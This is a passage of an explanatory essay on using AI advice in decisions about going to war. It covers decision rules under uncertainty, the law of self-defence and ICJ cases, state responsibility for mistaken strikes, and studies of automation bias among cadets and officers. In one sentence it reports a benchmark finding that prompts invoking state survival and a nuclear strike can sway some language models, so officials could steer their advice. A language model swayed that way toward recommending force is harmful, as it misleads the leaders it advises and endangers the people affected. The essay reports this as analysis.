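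Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst loss is smallest. In the running example the worst losses are 60 for waiting, 35 for reinforcing and 50 for striking, so maximin also favours reinforcing. But *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which give the same answer only in special cases.

For example, suppose the loss from reinforcing before an attack is 52 instead of 35. Striking first now has the smallest worst-case loss, 50, so maximin recommends it even if everyone agrees that an attack is very unlikely. Minimax regret still favours reinforcing, whose largest regret is 22. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, calls maximin choices "often too conservative". In a crisis, a choice that is conservative in this sense could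 start an unnecessary war.

*Learning Against Nature* (2026) gives a further reason to avoid maximin. Maximin assumes the worst about how informative the evidence is, so it treats the evidence as worthless and leads the decision maker to ignore it. Minimax regret avoids this because ignoring good evidence would also cause regret. But the paper finds that some regret-based methods produce beliefs that depend heavily on the stakes and often put all the probability on one outcome. An adviser shouldn't present such a belief as an estimate of what the rival will do.

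Minimax regret also has a weakness in that adding a terrible option can change which of the other options ranks first. Suppose staff add a plan to disband the border forces, which would save 28 points if the rival is peaceful and lose 500 if it attacks. Nobody wants this plan, which has the highest expected loss of the four options at any *p* between 0.15 and 0.95. But adding it raises the regret of every other option by 28 points if the rival is peaceful. The largest regret becomes 33 for reinforcing and remains 30 for waiting, so waiting now ranks first. An adviser who receives a ranking based on regret should check whether it changes when staff remove the options that no one would choose.

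### What waiting for information is worth

A government can sometimes put off the decision while it learns more. At a 60% chance of attack, reinforcing is best, with an expected loss of 23. A government that could learn for certain what the rival intends before acting would strike first if an attack was coming, for a loss of 30, and otherwise wait, for a loss of 0. Its expected loss would be 0.6 × 30, or 18. Certainty would therefore reduce the expected loss by 5 points, which is the most any intelligence operation could be worth in this example.

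The rival may attack before the investigation ends. Suppose there is a one in three chance of this if the rival intends to attack. The border would then have no reinforcements, and the loss would be 60. The expected loss from delaying is 0.6 × (1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 30), or 24, which is worse than reinforcing at once. Delaying is worthwhile only if the chance that an intended attack comes during the investigation is below about 28%.

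New information rarely settles the question. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations in which analysts give a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound but have different expectations about the next month. The table applies the same figures to a 70% chance of attack and assumes that the rival won't attack during the month. Reinforcing immediately has an expected loss of 26.

| What the analysts expect to learn within a month | Expected loss if the government waits to find out | Saving |
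|---|---|---|
| The estimate is equally likely to become 60%, 70% or 80% | 26 | 0 |
| 5% chance of ruling out an attack, 75% chance that the estimate rises to 80%, 20% chance that it falls to 50% | 25.75 | 0.25 |
| 15% chance of ruling out an attack, 35% chance of confirming one, 50% chance of learning nothing | 23.5 | 2.5 |

The month gains nothing in the first case, because information is valuable only if it could change the choice, and reinforcing is best at 60%, 70% and 80%. The later estimates average 70% in all three cases, as they should, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise ought to raise it now. A warning system can be checked the same way, since if its probabilities usually rise in the second week of a crisis, its first-week probabilities are too low.

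The search for bin Laden shows how the value of waiting can fall. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama asked for more intelligence in autumn 2010, when there were still other ways to collect it. By spring the agencies had tried every feasible method without identifying who was in the compound, and each week gave the occupants more time to notice the surveillance. The evidence was still circumstantial, but waiting was no longer likely to improve it.

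President Bush faced the opposite situation in 2007, when analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme. They had found no other parts of the programme, so the CIA director could report only "low confidence" in that judgement. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies could still learn more about it. Bush decided not to strike, and Israel destroyed the reactor later that year. Bush held back at a higher probability than the one at which Obama acted, which makes sense because Bush could wait with little risk, while delay was becoming riskier for Obama.

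Disagreement among analysts isn't a good reason to delay a decision if no new information is expected. In a study by Friedman and Zeckhauser, 223 national security officials were more willing to delay when analysts disagreed, even if the analysts didn't expect further investigation to change their assessment by much. In a crisis, an adviser can ask what the staff might learn in the next 48 hours, and whether it could move *p* below 17% or above 90%. If it couldn't, the government has little reason to wait.

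### A small chance of catastrophe

So far the largest loss in the running example has been 60. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that striking first leads to a catastrophe, such as nuclear war, with a loss of 10,000. This adds 10 points to the expected loss from striking, which becomes 60 − 20*p*. Striking is then never the best option. Even if an attack is certain, striking has an expected loss of 40, compared with 35 for reinforcing.

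The recommendation now depends on a probability that nobody can verify. To show with 95% confidence that a first strike has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a government would need a record of about 3,000 comparable strikes that caused none. Simulated strikes wouldn't count, because their results would only reflect the designers' assumptions.

A seemingly trivial change in the chance of catastrophe can reverse the advice. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it adds one point to striking, and striking is the best option when *p* exceeds 92%. If the chance is more than 1 in 2,000, striking is never best. An adviser who reads that the risk of nuclear escalation is "remote" can't tell these cases apart. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the word, as US intelligence reports use it, could mean one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a million. In the running example, those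 chances would add 1,000 points, 100 points or a hundredth of a point.

Small probabilities of catastrophe can also support force. Suppose an official replies that if the rival attacks, there is a 1 in 500 chance that it will use nuclear weapons, and that a first strike would prevent this. That adds 20 points to the loss from reinforcing before an attack. Even with the 10 points still added to the loss from striking, a strike becomes the best option when *p* is above 79%. Neither official has evidence for their probability. Including a catastrophe for only one option biases the ranking against that option, so it helps to ask whether each option, including waiting, could lead to one.

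Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem because it ignores how likely each outcome is. If nuclear war could follow a strike, the largest regret from striking is close to 10,000, whether the chance of war is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. If nuclear war could also follow reinforcing, both options have a largest regret of nearly 10,000. The choice would then depend on minor differences between two imagined nuclear wars, which is a poor basis for the decision.

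It is more useful to calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to cancel the advantage of striking. At a 95% chance of attack, striking is better than reinforcing by 2.5 points, and a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe cancels that advantage. Leaders can discuss whether they would bet their country on the true chance being lower, even if they don't know what it is.

### The dispute over deep uncertainty

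Lempert, a RAND researcher, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to consequences. An international crisis often involves both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether an adviser should still give a probability.

Friedman says in Hamilton College's *Confronting the Fog of War* that "probability assessments cannot be avoided." The running example supports him. A minister who refuses to estimate *p* but orders reinforcements is acting as if it were between 17% and 90%, at least if the minister accepts the example's loss figures and wants the lowest expected loss. *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, a chapter from a book by Friedman, argues that treating such estimates as meaningless has implications that no foreign policy analyst could accept.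 For example, an analyst who treated them as meaningless couldn't say that a hostile neighbour massing its tanks is more likely to attack than a friendly one that isn't.

Friedman and Zeckhauser go further and argue that, when a choice has to be made now, a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single figure. If *p* is equally likely to be 15% or 95%, the expected loss from reinforcing is the average of 9.5 and 33.5, which is 21.5. The loss is the same if *p* is 55%, the average of the two probabilities. Doubt about *p* is therefore no reason to favour a different option, unless the government can wait and learn more.

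The arithmetic is correct, but it needs a weight for each value in the range, and those weights may be as hard to justify as the original probability. If nothing else is known, Friedman and Zeckhauser would treat a range as its midpoint. If "remote" means anything from 0 to 10%, it becomes 5%, which they admit may grossly exaggerate what the analysts meant. For the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, 5% would add 500 points to striking. Although reasonable for an ordinary event, the midpoint of a wide range is a very poor guess for an event that might be a thousand times rarer.

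Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, argues for relying less on prediction, because the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. His method starts with a proposed plan, tests it against many possible futures, and revises it so that it does tolerably well in more of them. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, the method is meant to answer questions such as what distinguishes the futures in which a plan fails and what would let the plan succeed in more of them.

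In the running example, reinforcing does worst when an attack breaks through the defences, which the simulation gave a 75% chance of holding. If the government can raise that chance to 84%, perhaps with more air defences, the loss from reinforcing before an attack falls just below 30. Reinforcing is then better than striking whether or not the rival was going to attack, so it no longer matters whether *p* is above 90%. The extra defences would cost something, but engineers can test air defences much more easily than anyone can test *p*.

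Robust methods can test a plan only against futures that someone has thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this point about decision theory in general, which deals with "known unknowns" but not with those nobody has listed. The choice of futures can also bring probabilities back without staff noticing. If they test a plan against 50 futures in which the rival attacks and 10 in which it doesn't, and then count how often the plan succeeds, they have in effect assumed an 83% chance of attack.

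Much of the experience with these methods also comes from slower problems. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, applies his approach to climate change, where a government can keep revising its plan for decades. In a crisis, a government may have two days to decide, and it can't undo a strike. This suggests doing the analysis in peacetime, when staff have time to look for the futures in which each plan fails.

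The most serious objection to seeking a tolerable result is that caution also leads to deaths. Suppose each point of loss stands for 1,000 deaths. If *p* is 95%, reinforcing instead of striking leads to 2,500 more deaths on average. If the defences have only a 50% chance of holding, it leads to 16,750 more. A leader who considered the evidence too uncertain to act on would have to explain that to the families of people killed in an attack the system had predicted.

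This is a strong objection to treating restraint as harmless, but a weaker one to robust choice, because minimax regret includes the deaths that waiting would cause. That is why it rules out waiting in the running example. The objection also applies to unnecessary strikes. If a government strikes a rival that wasn't going to attack, the loss is 45 points, or 45,000 deaths, greater than if it had reinforced, and the government has caused the war itself.

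The two schools differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Friedman and Zeckhauser want leaders to be told separately how far an estimate might shift, and Lempert's method can use probabilities to examine a plan's weak points. Both allow an adviser to ask what someone would have to believe for an option to be best. With the original losses, a minister who wants to strike first would have to defend a probability of attack above 90% and a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 2,000. If the minister can't defend both, the system's exact estimate of *p* doesn't matter.

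## Testing the option against the law of self-defence

A minister who could defend both of those figures might still have no legal right to strike first. International law doesn't permit force just because it has the lowest expected loss, so the top-ranked option must also pass separate legal tests.

### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using or threatening armed force against each other. An ultimatum therefore needs a legal check too, even if a ranking lists it as a milder alternative to force. The main exceptions to the prohibition are self-defence and force authorised by the UN Security Council. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must immediately report the measures it takes to the Security Council, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary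 to maintain peace.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in 1986 that a use of force is an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious. The US government disagrees and treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as equivalent. Designers who label border skirmishes as armed attacks in a warning system are therefore taking a side in a legal dispute.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Necessity means that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available. Proportionality means that the response is not excessive for ending the attack. Article 51 mentions neither requirement, but both bind states as customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as legally required.

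The position also depends on timing, as Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains:

| When the state responds | Position in law | Prediction that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| During an attack | Lawful if necessary and proportionate | What it would take to stop the attack |
| After an attack, with more expected | Generally accepted | Whether the attacks will resume |
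| Long after an attack, with no more expected | An illegal reprisal | None |
| Before an attack that is imminent | Lawyers disagree | Whether the attack is unavoidable, and how soon it will come |
| Before an attack that is merely possible | No legal basis, in Roscini's view | None |

The dispute over whether a state may strike first in self-defence goes back to 1837, when Britain destroyed the Caroline, an American steamboat. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Taken literally, this would rule out any first strike that a staff had spent two days comparing with other options. Deeks and colleagues describe some lawyers' more permissive view that a state may act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", particularly against cyber operations or weapons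 of mass destruction. Roscini would allow a first strike, if at all, only when the enemy's attack is unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything else.

A probability of attack without a time frame can't show that an attack is imminent. In one forecast, a system might give a 10% chance of attack within three days, 30% within a month and 90% within a year. A briefing paper that reported only "90%" would make a distant danger look immediate.

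### Two meanings of proportionality

The law on the conduct of war has its own proportionality rule, which applies to each attack separately. The civilian harm commanders expect from an attack must not be excessive compared with the direct military advantage they expect. Under the law of self-defence, lawyers instead compare the whole response with its defensive purpose.

A campaign can fail the test of self-defence even if each strike in it passes the test for a single attack. Suppose a rival's army crosses the border and the defender plans 400 air strikes. Lawyers check each strike and conclude that it would destroy an important military target and kill about two civilians, which they don't consider excessive. After the first 50 strikes, the rival withdraws and shows no sign of returning. Each of the other 350 strikes might still pass the test for a single attack, but together they would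 kill about 700 civilians without serving a defensive purpose.

Conversely, Roscini notes that destroying a civilian business whose profits pay for the enemy's war might help to stop an attack. The law of self-defence might allow this, but the law on the conduct of war would still prohibit it as an attack on a civilian object.

The self-defence test covers harm that the proportionality test for individual strikes leaves out, including harm to soldiers and military property. Targeting software that estimates civilian deaths from each strike therefore gives a government only part of the information it needs to apply the self-defence test, even if every estimate is accurate.

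Lawyers also disagree about how to measure proportionality in self-defence. On one view, the response should roughly match the attack in scale and effects. Roscini and most scholars prefer to compare the response with what defence requires. If a rival seizes an island and kills three people, 300 people might die in retaking it. That response would fail the matching test but could still be proportionate to what defence requires. If the rival instead kills 50 soldiers in a raid and clearly has no plans for another, killing 50 of its soldiers in return would match the attack but defend nobody. Programmers might favour matching because it is easier to calculate and, as Roscini accepts, to encode, but that is a poor reason for a government to change its interpretation of the law.

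### What the court looked at

The ICJ rejected the claim of self-defence in all three of these cases:

| Case | Claim | Facts that counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States (1986) | The United States was defending El Salvador against rebels who received help from Nicaragua | US action began months after El Salvador had repelled the rebels' main offensive; it included mining ports and attacking oil installations |
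| Oil Platforms (Iran v. United States, 2003) | The United States was responding to attacks on shipping, including a mine that damaged one of its warships | Nobody had established who laid the mine; the ship didn't sink and nobody died; the US response destroyed two frigates and other vessels and aircraft |
| Armed Activities (Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda, 2005) | Uganda was responding to cross-border attacks by insurgents | Ugandan forces took airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border, where the insurgents did not operate |

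The judges considered dates, distances, targets and damage, all of which software can record or estimate. For example, a program could flag any proposed target far from where the attacks began. But distance is only an indication, because, as Roscini points out, strikes far from the border may be proportionate against a full-scale invasion, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In Oil Platforms, the court also refused to assess the strikes on the platforms in isolation from the larger operation. A system that recommends one limited strike at a time could miss that the operation as a whole is excessive, because each recommendation might look modest.

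The judgment came 15 years after the US strikes of April 1988. A government might have to explain an AI recommendation long after the supplier has withdrawn the model, so it needs to keep the exact version used, the data the model received and everything the model produced.

These cases concerned responses to attacks that had allegedly already happened. They offer little guidance on how a court would treat a forecast.

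### Necessity

A state doesn't have to try every peaceful measure before it uses force if it could reasonably expect those measures to fail, so the test already includes a prediction. Roscini thinks AI could help estimate whether sanctions, negotiations or defensive cyber measures would be sufficient, and whether action by the Security Council would protect the state. AI might also estimate whether an attack will recur. He compares this with the software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, though he doubts there are enough past armed attacks to train an equivalent for states.

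Suppose a rival shells a border town and then stops. A system estimates a 60% chance that the shelling will resume within a month if the government does nothing, and a 20% chance if it imposes sanctions. Data could in principle support both estimates, but it can't determine whether a 20% chance of more shelling is low enough to make sanctions a reasonable alternative to force. Ministers have to decide that, and they might accept the risk if the shelling would damage some empty warehouses but reject it if it would kill 5,000 people.

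Predictions about peaceful alternatives matter most before an attack, when they are also hardest to test. They matter least during an attack, because lawyers then presume almost automatically that peaceful measures won't be enough.

The running example shows that a higher-ranked option can be harder to justify legally. At a 95% chance of attack, striking first scores 2.5 points higher than reinforcing. But reinforcing is peaceful, and the defences have a 75% chance of holding, so the government would struggle to argue that it had no reasonable alternative to striking. If it reinforced and the rival then attacked, its right to fight back would be beyond dispute.

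It would be better for lawyers to assess each option's legality separately than for staff to add a penalty for illegality to the strike's expected loss, because a large enough military advantage would outweigh the penalty. The lawyers should mark the options they consider illegal. These options should stay visible, with the lawyers' reasons, so that ministers can question the lawyers' judgment.

The requirement of necessity also applies for as long as the fighting continues. A blockade that was necessary on Monday may stop being necessary on Thursday if the rival agrees to withdraw, so one legal opinion at the start isn't enough.

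### Proportionality

Engineers can already model some of the effects that matter for proportionality, such as the area a bomb will damage. Roscini adds estimates of where civilians will be, how much damage infrastructure and the environment will suffer, and which targets to strike to stop the attack most effectively. These estimates could show that a smaller operation would achieve the same purpose.

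However, an accurate estimate of harm doesn't determine whether the harm is excessive. A ranking may also omit some of the harm that the law covers. Suppose the losses in the running example include only the government's own side, and each point stands for 1,000 deaths. If striking first would kill 4,000 more people on the rival's side than reinforcing would, counting those deaths equally adds 4 points to the strike's losses and raises its threshold from 90% to 98%. The law doesn't prescribe equal weights, but a government that left these people out of the calculation couldn't use the result to show that its response was proportionate.

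Nuclear weapons require an even harder judgement. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the ICJ couldn't rule out their legality in extreme self-defence, when the survival of a state is at stake. Before recommending nuclear use, a system would have to judge whether a crisis had reached that point. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed that a prompt that raises both survival and a nuclear strike can sway some language models, so an official could steer the advice by describing the crisis in those terms.

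### Roscini's case for caution

Roscini accepts that AI could make these assessments faster, better informed and less subject to anger or misjudgement. His main doubt is whether programmers can encode concepts such as "reasonable" and "excessive". A speed limit is easy to encode because it is a number that a driver either exceeds or doesn't, but necessity has no such number.

Deeks and colleagues add that each state would train its system on examples that reflect its own view of the law. A government that interprets self-defence broadly would get a more permissive system than a cautious government would, and a new government might want to change the system it inherits. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues more generally that developers build legal interpretations and value judgements into military technology in peacetime, and that these can later influence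 the people who use it in war.

The encoding objection is strongest against software that follows written rules. A language model can write a fluent assessment of necessity without anyone defining "reasonable" in code, but it can probably write an equally fluent one that reaches the opposite conclusion. A legal adviser could ask for both and check the factual claims on which they differ, such as whether the rival has answered an offer of talks. Checking those claims is more useful than relying on the model's verdict, which adds very little.

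Roscini also worries about losing human restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an officer on a Soviet submarine refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo while American depth charges exploded nearby. Roscini wonders whether AI would also have advised against launching it. The question is fair, but the officer had to overrule a human commander who wanted to launch it.

False alarms are a more concrete problem. A system might wrongly classify unusual activity on an unfriendly state's computer networks as preparation for an attack, and the government might then use force when none was necessary. Roscini cites an account that Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, misidentified people in 10% of cases during testing.

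### Why "90%" is not enough

Roscini writes that it would arguably not be enough for a system to report a 90% likelihood of an armed attack. He objects that the figure comes without grounds, so a figure of 99% would not be acceptable either. At a minimum, the system would have to show how it reached its conclusion.

A state that claims self-defence has to prove its case. In Oil Platforms, the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". The United States had to show that the platforms were legitimate military targets, and the judges found its evidence insufficient. If nobody can explain a percentage, judges, allies and the Security Council cannot examine the basis for it. Deeks and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as an explanation.

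They also give the example of Israel, whose openness about the information behind its strike on the Syrian reactor helped persuade other states that the strike was legitimate. But evidence that persuades governments may not satisfy a court, and secrecy limits what a state can publish. If the 90% figure rests on an intercepted call between two generals, publishing the evidence could end the interception.

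Even a well-supported 90% probability of attack covers only part of the legal case, because it doesn't show whether talks could prevent the attack or how much force would stop it. An adviser could ask for three separate files: the evidence that an attack is imminent, the reasons for expecting each peaceful measure to fail, and the link between each proposed target and ending the attack. If the second file is empty, a higher probability of attack doesn't make up for the missing reasons.

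### Acting years ahead

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue that better prediction should allow states to act much earlier. They accept that the law doesn't generally allow this now. A state that acts in 2021 against an attack it expects in 2029 can hardly claim that force is its last resort, because it has eight years to try something else.

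Their solution is to apply the necessity test at the later date. A future machine, which they call an embodied AI, would calculate every move and countermove. The state could act in 2021 if the machine found that force would be the last resort in 2029 and that acting sooner would probably do less harm. The machine would first have to confirm that the threat was real and grave. It would also have to choose lawful targets and consider the aftermath, including whether the other country could rebuild.

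Their concern about waiting is reasonable, since a state that has to wait until it is attacked may lose people whom earlier action would have saved. But much of their article is about influence operations, such as propaganda meant to destabilise a hostile government, so it is weak support for bombing someone eight years early. They concede that such operations arguably don't count as force. If so, a state wouldn't need a right of self-defence to carry them out, though other rules might still prohibit them.

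Roscini replies that the proposal mistakes probability for certainty. Grimal and Pollard compare their machine to a chess program. They acknowledge that chess is different because it has a fixed board and a short list of legal moves, but they expect technology to improve. Even so, small doubts accumulate over long periods. A forecast with a 95% chance of remaining correct through each year has only a 66% chance of remaining correct for eight years. A state that acted on it would have about a one in three chance of attacking a country that was never going to attack. Roscini compares this to Philip K. Dick's story *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people who haven't broken any law.

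He adds that even a certain forecast wouldn't establish necessity, because the government would still have to show that no peaceful measure could prevent the attack. This is harder to show the more time the government has before the attack. A machine that could calculate every move for eight years should also be able to find the concession, alliance or defence that would change the rival's mind. So better prediction could make a first strike harder to justify.

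The proposal would also apply to both sides. With a similar machine, the rival would foresee the strike planned for 2021 and could claim a right to act in 2020.

### Responsibility for a mistake

Suppose a government strikes first because of a system's warning and then learns that no attack was coming. Deeks and colleagues argue that a state is responsible for what its algorithms do, just as it is for what its officials do. It can't avoid responsibility by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the output.

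In the policy briefs compiled by Erskine, Deeks concludes that such an error would probably break international law unless the state had made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake, or had another recognised excuse. A mistake is honest if the officials believed that an attack was coming, and objectively reasonable if a careful government with the same information could have believed it too. A government would have a fair case if it had tested the system on similar crises and confirmed the warning with an independent source, but not if it had ignored a rising number of false alarms, even if its ministers were sincere.

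The law is still unsettled on whether a state is responsible when it uses force in mistaken self-defence. In 1988 a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. The US government suggested that such a mistake might not make a state legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. But the crew had only minutes to decide, and a government that studied a ranking for two days would find it harder to excuse the same kind of error. The "strict and objective" requirement in Oil Platforms also leaves less room for honest mistakes. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines the related question of whether responsibility under Article 2(4) is subjective, so that a state's intentions matter, or objective, so that only its actions do.

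The availability of AI could raise the standard of care. A state has to judge necessity and proportionality using all the information reasonably available at the time, and Roscini suggests that AI will make more information available. If a tested system had predicted that sanctions would probably work, a government that bombed anyway would find it harder to defend its decision as reasonable. That could discourage ministers from consulting the system, because a prediction they ignored might later become evidence against them. A rule requiring staff to run and record the analysis before any proposal to use force would prevent ministers from avoiding it.

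A state wouldn't automatically meet the higher standard by using AI. Deeks and colleagues expect states to test a system before using it, know its limits and keep monitoring it. Deeks also recommends testing allied countries' systems against one another, because two systems that work well separately may behave unexpectedly when they interact.

A legal excuse might not prevent a war. Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and advises against replacing people with systems that aren't more accurate. She also recommends reviewing errors openly. Openness could matter within hours of a mistaken strike, because the country that was hit must also show that force is necessary before it responds. If it believes the strike was an error and no more are coming, it has no lawful reason to strike back. The government that made the mistake would therefore have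 good reason to share its records quickly, even if they were embarrassing.

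## How leaders and staff weigh the advice

People can defer to a machine too readily (automation bias) or reject its advice even when it is better than human judgement (algorithm aversion). The crew of the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 may have shown algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, followed their own wrong judgement.

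Researchers can't run experiments on real decisions to go to war, so they mostly study tasks such as identifying aircraft or choosing targets.

### The aircraft test

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Each person judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. They gave their own answer first, and in most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

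Kahn and colleagues report that automation bias in this survey followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Respondents knew little about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly. People were also more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as well tested.

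In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains officers for the US Army. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the easy rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
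| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed their answer when it was "still being tested" | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But the public could hardly do the task, scoring little better in practice rounds than the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who can't identify an aircraft has good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested. Nobody told the participants that the advice was wrong about half the time, so some of what was counted as bias in the experiment was reasonable trust in a misleading description. A minister who relies on a vendor's false claims about testing would be in the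 same position.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training made the cadets more careful, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and they took the test three years later than the public. Cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The result is therefore weak support for sending officials on a short AI course.

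The aversion figures are harder to interpret, and they don't show that people reject almost half of the good advice they get. Kahn and colleagues describe counting rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, and they report 1,592 of them. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, should produce only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also warn that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

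The description of the adviser's testing made almost no difference to the young members of the public, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates for both groups, so the ratio is safer to use than the percentages. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence. Relying more on a tested system is sensible if the claim of testing is true, but in this experiment the claim was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. An officer who responded as the cadets did would be easily misled by dishonest test results.

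### Officers and targeting

Soldiers may also reject advice more readily when people could die. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study with two experiments, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Despite widespread fears of automation bias, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

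Rejecting a recommendation to bomb a crowded building isn't necessarily a mistake, so "aversion" may be too negative a word for some of these rejections. It's also unclear whether the same people would reject advice to hold back. In a crisis, a leader who wants to strike might find good reasons to doubt a machine that recommends waiting but accept one that recommends force. To find out, an experiment would need to vary whether the advice favors force or restraint.

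Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to senior command than cadets are. His conjoint experiment described invented systems that differed in several features at once and measured how each feature changed the officers' answers. The survey took place in October 2023 (*AI, Trust, and the War-Room*, 2025), so it predates today's language models.

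In his policy brief for Erskine's collection, Lushenko reports that the officers generally trusted AI. They trusted it more when its use was non-lethal, when it was very precise and when a human oversaw it. They also gave weight to the protection of civilians and soldiers, the contribution to the mission, and regulation, particularly international regulation. But in *Trust but verify* (2024), he reports that service members doubted the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparable power.

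The two findings can both be true, because an officer might welcome software that compares plans and still not want to fight beside a robot. Both concern what officers say about trust, which may differ from what they do with a recommendation during a crisis. Because officers prefer human oversight, they may also trust a system in the war room on the assumption that a human checks it, even when they are the only people available to do so.

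Good performance can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a warning system has been right about a rival's military exercises for two years, its users will probably trust it most at the start of a new kind of crisis, when its record is the least reliable guide to its accuracy.

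The aircraft test also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system didn't alert them. For example, an analyst who notices field hospitals moving forward might say nothing because the screen still shows a 5% chance of attack. This error doesn't involve following a recommendation, so a staff could pass the aircraft test easily and still miss an attack.

Decisions about war differ from the test in other ways. In the easy rounds, a cadet could check the advice by looking at the wing, but a minister has no such direct way to check an estimated 70% chance of attack. The cadets also decided alone and in seconds, while leaders often have hours to argue. Arguing might help them spot a bad recommendation, or they might talk one another into accepting it.

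### The case for using the advice

The philosopher Karina Vold argues in Erskine's collection that people overlook software built to support human thinking because they focus on machines that act alone. She says such software can support abilities such as memory, attention, planning, comprehension, self-control and quantitative reasoning. Leaders who use it well could gain a large strategic advantage.

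Much of this help doesn't depend on predicting war accurately. In the running example, three options and two possible intentions produce six losses, and few people could recalculate the ranking in their heads each time someone changed a figure. Software can do it instantly. It could also remind tired participants on Wednesday night that on Monday they had agreed not to strike if the chance of attack was below 90%. They might have good reasons to change their minds, but they would have to state them.

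Vold warns that a tool someone uses constantly can become part of how that person thinks, so changing it or suddenly losing it can impair the person's judgement. She wants regulators to monitor such systems continuously. She also notes that software which models its users to improve their performance can become a means of surveillance or manipulation.

Wheeler and Holmes want leaders in nuclear crises to have what they call security dilemma sensibility. A leader with this quality is open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognises that his or her own actions may have contributed to it. They use thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer to explore how AI could help leaders recognise such fear.

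Estimating why a rival might attack could substantially reduce a government's expected loss. Suppose the 70% chance of attack consists of a 50% chance that the rival has already decided to attack and a 20% chance that it will attack only because it expects to be attacked first. Cancelling a provocative exercise, and telling the rival so, might remove the 20%. If it did, and the government also reinforced its border, the expected loss would fall from 26 to 20, provided the reinforcements didn't frighten the rival again. A system that predicts only whether the rival will attack can't identify this reduction.

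Human staffs often miss this kind of explanation, as US intelligence did in 1984, so ignoring software isn't a safe alternative. But a thought experiment can't show that a real system would have recognised Soviet fear without hindsight. An aggressive rival could also pretend to be frightened to win concessions. Wheeler and Holmes warn that too much reliance on data could depersonalise diplomacy. They think trust often comes from meeting in person, and that AI can't replace those meetings. A leader could make modest use of their idea by having the software list the rival's moves beside the government's own, and then asking the rival about them.

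### What reliance could do to restraint

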